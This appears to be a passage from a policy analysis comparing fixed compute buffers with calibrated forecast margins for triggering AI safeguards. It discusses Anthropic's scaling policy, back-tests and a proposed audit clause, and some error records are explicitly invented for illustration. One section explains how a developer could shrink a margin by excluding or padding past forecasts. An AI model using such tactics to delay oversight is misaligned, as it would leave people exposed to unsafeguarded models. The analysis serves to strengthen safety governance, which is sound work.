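The code gives no number or formula, but its mention of the accuracy of past assessments is closer to a calibrated margin than anything in the three company policies. However, a company applies this margin when it judges a model and doesn't subtract it from the dates it estimates under Measure 1.1. A company could meet both measures without working out a warning date.

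### Acting as if a model had crossed

Anthropic's 2025 policy also triggered safeguards early by requiring the company to show, after full testing, that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having reached it, add the stronger safeguards, and check whether the model was also near the next level. Anthropic expected that it might therefore have stronger safeguards in place for a substantial period while its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

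The rule needs no estimate of the crossing date, and it rewards more convincing tests by letting a company wait longer. But it applies only once a model exists, so it provides no lead time. Anthropic's policy allowed for this with interim measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights. A developer that wants to avoid such measures still needs a forecast.

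The rule also makes it harder to build a record of forecast errors. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has little reason to find out when a model crosses the original threshold, so it may never learn how far off the forecast was. It should keep testing against that threshold even after adding the safeguards.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI research that AI-driven progress meets when the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a stock-market filing in which Anthropic discussed this threshold. In the first, on 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the second, on 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not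 meet the threshold. In the third version, a day later, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its forecast for future models.

Acting on expectations makes sense here, because benchmark results show faster research only after that research has produced a model. But as Zinner notes, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so nobody will be able to calculate how early or late the forecast was. If the company had given a median date and a date by which it saw a 10% chance, the forecast could have been added to the public record.

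Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A forecast made in February would therefore have been about a somewhat different event from the one the company announced in November.

### Converting buffers into months

To compare a compute buffer with a margin in months, we need a growth rate. Anthropic's example of a normal year combines a threefold increase in compute with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it grows 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years. The table also includes 30-fold growth, the top of the range implied by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

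| Growth per year | Time to grow 6-fold | Time to grow 4-fold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 30-fold | 6.3 months | 4.9 months | 5.5-fold |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

Anthropic's 2023 buffer could give less time than the second column suggests. If one test just fails to trigger and the next comes after fourfold growth in effective compute, the model then needs only 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. That takes 2.2 months at ninefold annual growth and 1.1 months at 81-fold. The tests run every three months would usually trigger sooner. At ninefold annual growth, they would leave at least 6.8 months.

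The conversion also assumes steady growth from one model to the next, but compute accumulates much faster within a single training run. In a three-month run at constant speed, cumulative compute grows sixfold over the last two and a half months.

The last column shows the effect of faster progress on a fixed reporting schedule. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute can grow ninefold between two Risk Reports published six months apart, which is more than the entire old buffer. Each report can also describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. To reduce this gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

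The 81-fold case may no longer be hypothetical. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from that estimate and the policy that the threshold had already been crossed, and that the acceleration could compound. If the pace doubled once more, a sixfold buffer would last about 2.4 months.

### Testing buffers and margins on the same errors

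A buffer between tests is meant to cover only capability growth until the next test, not error in a long forecast. A buffer that falls short in the comparison below may therefore still be large enough for its purpose. The comparison matters because a developer with no record of its past forecast errors might just subtract a round number of months from its forecast.

The table applies four such distances to the invented record of 19 errors. The last column shows how bad a month without safeguards would have to be, relative to a month of having them early, for each distance to be the best choice.

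| Distance | Misses | Average time unprotected | Average time ready early | Relative cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-month buffer | 9 of 19 | 3.7 months | 2.7 months | About 1 |
| 9.8-month buffer (6-fold at 9-fold growth) | 6 of 19 | 2.2 months | 5.0 months | About 2 |
| 12-month buffer | 4 of 19 | 1.5 months | 6.5 months | About 3 |
| 20-month calibrated margin | 1 of 19 | 0.3 months | 13.3 months | About 9 to 18 |

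The calibrated margin has an unfair advantage because it is calculated from the same errors used to test it. A fairer test leaves out one error at a time and calculates the 90% margin from the other 18. This still gives one miss in 19, but the margin is 26 months in every case except one.

The 20-month margin has fewer misses than the 12-month buffer, but it isn't better for everyone. If a month with an unprotected dangerous model is only four times as bad as a month of early safeguards, the 12-month buffer has the lower average loss (12.6 units against 14.6). The six-month buffer is harder to defend, because a developer that uses it on this record is treating a month of exposure as no worse than a month of early safeguards.

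On the METR back-test, the two longer buffers do much better than the calibrated margin. The table covers the nine forecasts from May 2024 on, when the forecaster had three errors.

| Distance | Misses | Average time unprotected | Average time ready early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-month buffer | 6 of 9 | 1.5 months | 0.7 months |
| 9.8-month buffer | 1 of 9 | 0.1 months | 3.0 months |
| 12-month buffer | 0 of 9 | 0 | 5.2 months |
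| Calibrated margin, never updated (6.9 months) | 5 of 9 | 1.0 months | 1.0 months |
| Calibrated margin, updated in December 2024 (then 10.4 months) | 4 of 9 | 0.9 months | 2.9 months |

The 12-month buffer does better than the calibrated margin because progress sped up in 2024, and the three earlier errors did not reflect that change. With only three errors, though, the calibrated margin's nominal coverage was at most 75%. A forecaster who required 90% coverage would have had no finite margin and would have kept safeguards ready from the start.

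The 12-month buffer required nearly the same thing. These forecasts looked only 13 to 17 months ahead, so the buffer put the warning date an average of 2.4 months after the forecast was made. A six-month buffer would have done worse than the calibrated margin, and the fixed-buffer approach includes no rule for choosing between the two lengths.

### The case for buffers and the case for calibration

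A developer can include a buffer in its first policy, before it has made any forecasts. This matters a lot while only three public forecasts of hazardous capabilities have usable errors. A fixed number of months is also easy to audit, because an outsider needs the forecast date and the date the safeguards were ready, and doesn't have to judge which past forecasts belong in a record.

Experts can also adjust a buffer in response to news before the forecasting record reflects it. An expert who saw reasoning models arriving in September 2024 could have lengthened a buffer that week. The calibrated margin in the back-test stayed at 6.9 months until December, when the outcome of the first late forecast became known. Experts can be wrong about breaks in a trend too, but lengthening a buffer by mistake usually costs only money.

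The main weakness of a buffer is that no one is required to correct it. Anthropic, for example, doubted its sixfold figure but had no way to find a better one, so it removed the number. Google's framework lets the company test more often or move its alert thresholds if the buffer is no longer adequate, but it doesn't require either step or define "adequate". With a calibrated margin, the developer sets a miss rate and an update rule in advance. Anyone can then count the misses and compare them with the stated rate, and each new error changes the margin according to the rule.

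Developers could also calibrate the buffer between tests, and they would collect data for it faster than for crossing dates. Each interval between tests gives one measurement of growth in effective compute. Suppose the last nine intervals had growth factors of 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.2 (invented figures). If the next interval is exchangeable with these, its growth factor has a 90% chance of being at most 3.2, so the developer would set its alarm a factor of 3.2 below the threshold. A developer that tests every three months would have nine intervals in just over two years.

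Like other margins based on past data, this buffer can be too small when progress speeds up. If the pace doubled, each factor would be squared, and four of the nine would exceed 3.2. But the developer would see the change after one or two tests, much sooner than from threshold crossings.

### False precision

The 90% coverage reported for a 20-month margin is an average over possible records. At 95% confidence, the developer can claim only 77% coverage, and both figures assume exchangeability. A board that sees only "90%" may reasonably think the margin's reliability is settled.

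The developer should therefore publish both percentages, the number of errors they are based on, and the margin under at least one faster scenario. It should also round the margin up to a whole month, because many of the crossing dates are uncertain by a month or more.

Buffers can also seem more precise than they are. Anthropic's "sixfold" buffer sounded like a measurement, although the company had no reliable way to measure it. Openly describing a buffer as a judgement is more honest than presenting either a buffer or a calibrated margin as exact.

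### Choosing a flattering record

A developer that wants a short margin can get one without breaking the formula by leaving out large errors. It can find a reason to exclude each one, for example, that the crossing involved a new training method, another company's model, or a test that has since changed.

The table shows what a developer could do to the 19-error record while still claiming 90% coverage.

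| Change to the record | "90%" margin | Original errors that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 1 of 19 |
| Remove the four largest errors | 12 months | 4 of 19 |
| Remove the ten largest errors | 5 months | 10 of 19 |
| Add 20 easy forecasts, each late by three months or less | 14 months | 3 of 19 |

Padding the record with extra forecasts, as in the last row, is harder to catch than deleting forecasts, because every forecast is genuine and none is missing. An auditor has to check whether the added forecasts resemble the one the margin is for.

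A developer can choose a buffer of six months instead of twelve for its own benefit, but everyone can see that choice. It can shrink a calibrated margin just as selfishly by choosing which cases to exclude, and this can be hard to spot in a list of exclusions. In practice, such hidden choices are probably a bigger danger than any mathematical flaw in the method.

Secrecy makes this problem worse. According to Zinner, the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts of future models' scores. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about speeding up other developers, but the redactions prevent the public from knowing whether the record is complete or selective.

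### A combined clause for a safety policy

A policy can use a buffer where the record is weak and a calibrated margin where it is strong. Such a clause might read:

1. The company will have safeguards ready at least 12 months before the median date on which it forecasts that a model will reach the threshold.
2. If the 90% margin calculated from its register of past forecasts is longer, the company will use that margin. If the register is too short to give one, the company will say so publicly. It will then either prepare the safeguards now or use a scenario margin of at least 12 months, without claiming any coverage.
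3. The company will fix the threshold, the forecasting method, the coverage level and the rules for the register before it makes a forecast. Changes will apply only to later forecasts.
4. An outside auditor will receive every forecast on the day the company makes it. Each year, the auditor will recalculate the margin and publish the number of forecasts, misses and exclusions.
5. Within 30 days of discovering a miss, the company will recalculate the margin and every open warning date. If a new date has already passed, it will act as if a model had crossed that threshold.

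The 12-month minimum in the first part is a judgement. Six months could allow for infrequent tests detecting a crossing late, and the other six for a sudden jump in capabilities. If a threshold is forecast to be crossed in less than a year, the minimum requires safeguards to be ready immediately, and a company should understand this before it signs.

Taking the longer of the two distances would have given 20 months on the 19-error record, with one miss, and 12 months on the back-test, with none. A longer margin always covers at least as many crossings, so this choice doesn't weaken the conformal guarantee, but it means more time with safeguards that nobody needs yet.

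The third part would still let a company improve a threshold, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, but the company would have to keep scoring its old forecasts against the old definition. Otherwise, a revision could erase a forecast that was about to prove wrong.

The company could base the audit partly on the outside reviews in version 3.4. Anthropic requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, shows them a nearly unredacted report and lets them comment publicly on the redactions. But it guarantees such a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. An audit of forecasts has to begin much earlier, because the auditor needs to have each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasts can stay confidential until the outcomes are known.

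The fifth part has a precedent in the 2023 policy. If a model passed a threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down access to it, investigate, and change the policy to prevent a repeat, for example by testing more often. The clause adds a deadline and also applies the correction to forecasts that are still open.

That extension would have made a large difference in the back-test. When the first miss came to light in December 2024, three other forecasts were open, and all three would have missed if the new 10.4-month margin had applied only to new forecasts. Recalculating them with that margin would have moved two of the warning dates to early 2025, before the crossings in April. The third warning date would already have passed, but the developer would still have had two months to prepare before the crossing in February.

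The clause covers errors in the crossing date, but safeguards can also be late. A company can build a second record by comparing its own deadlines with the dates it finishes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* provides one entry. In February 2026, the company set a goal of matching all its outside bug hunters combined at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. If later projects run over, the company should lengthen its planned lead time.

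A company can still rewrite a voluntary policy before a clause becomes inconvenient. For example, Anthropic's board can approve a change that takes effect the day it is published. A regulator could make this harder by requiring any change that shortens a margin to wait until the forecasts already open have resolved. Under the EU code, a signatory could adopt the whole clause now, using its Measure 1.1 estimates as the forecasts and the register as its evidence of past accuracy under Measure 4.1.
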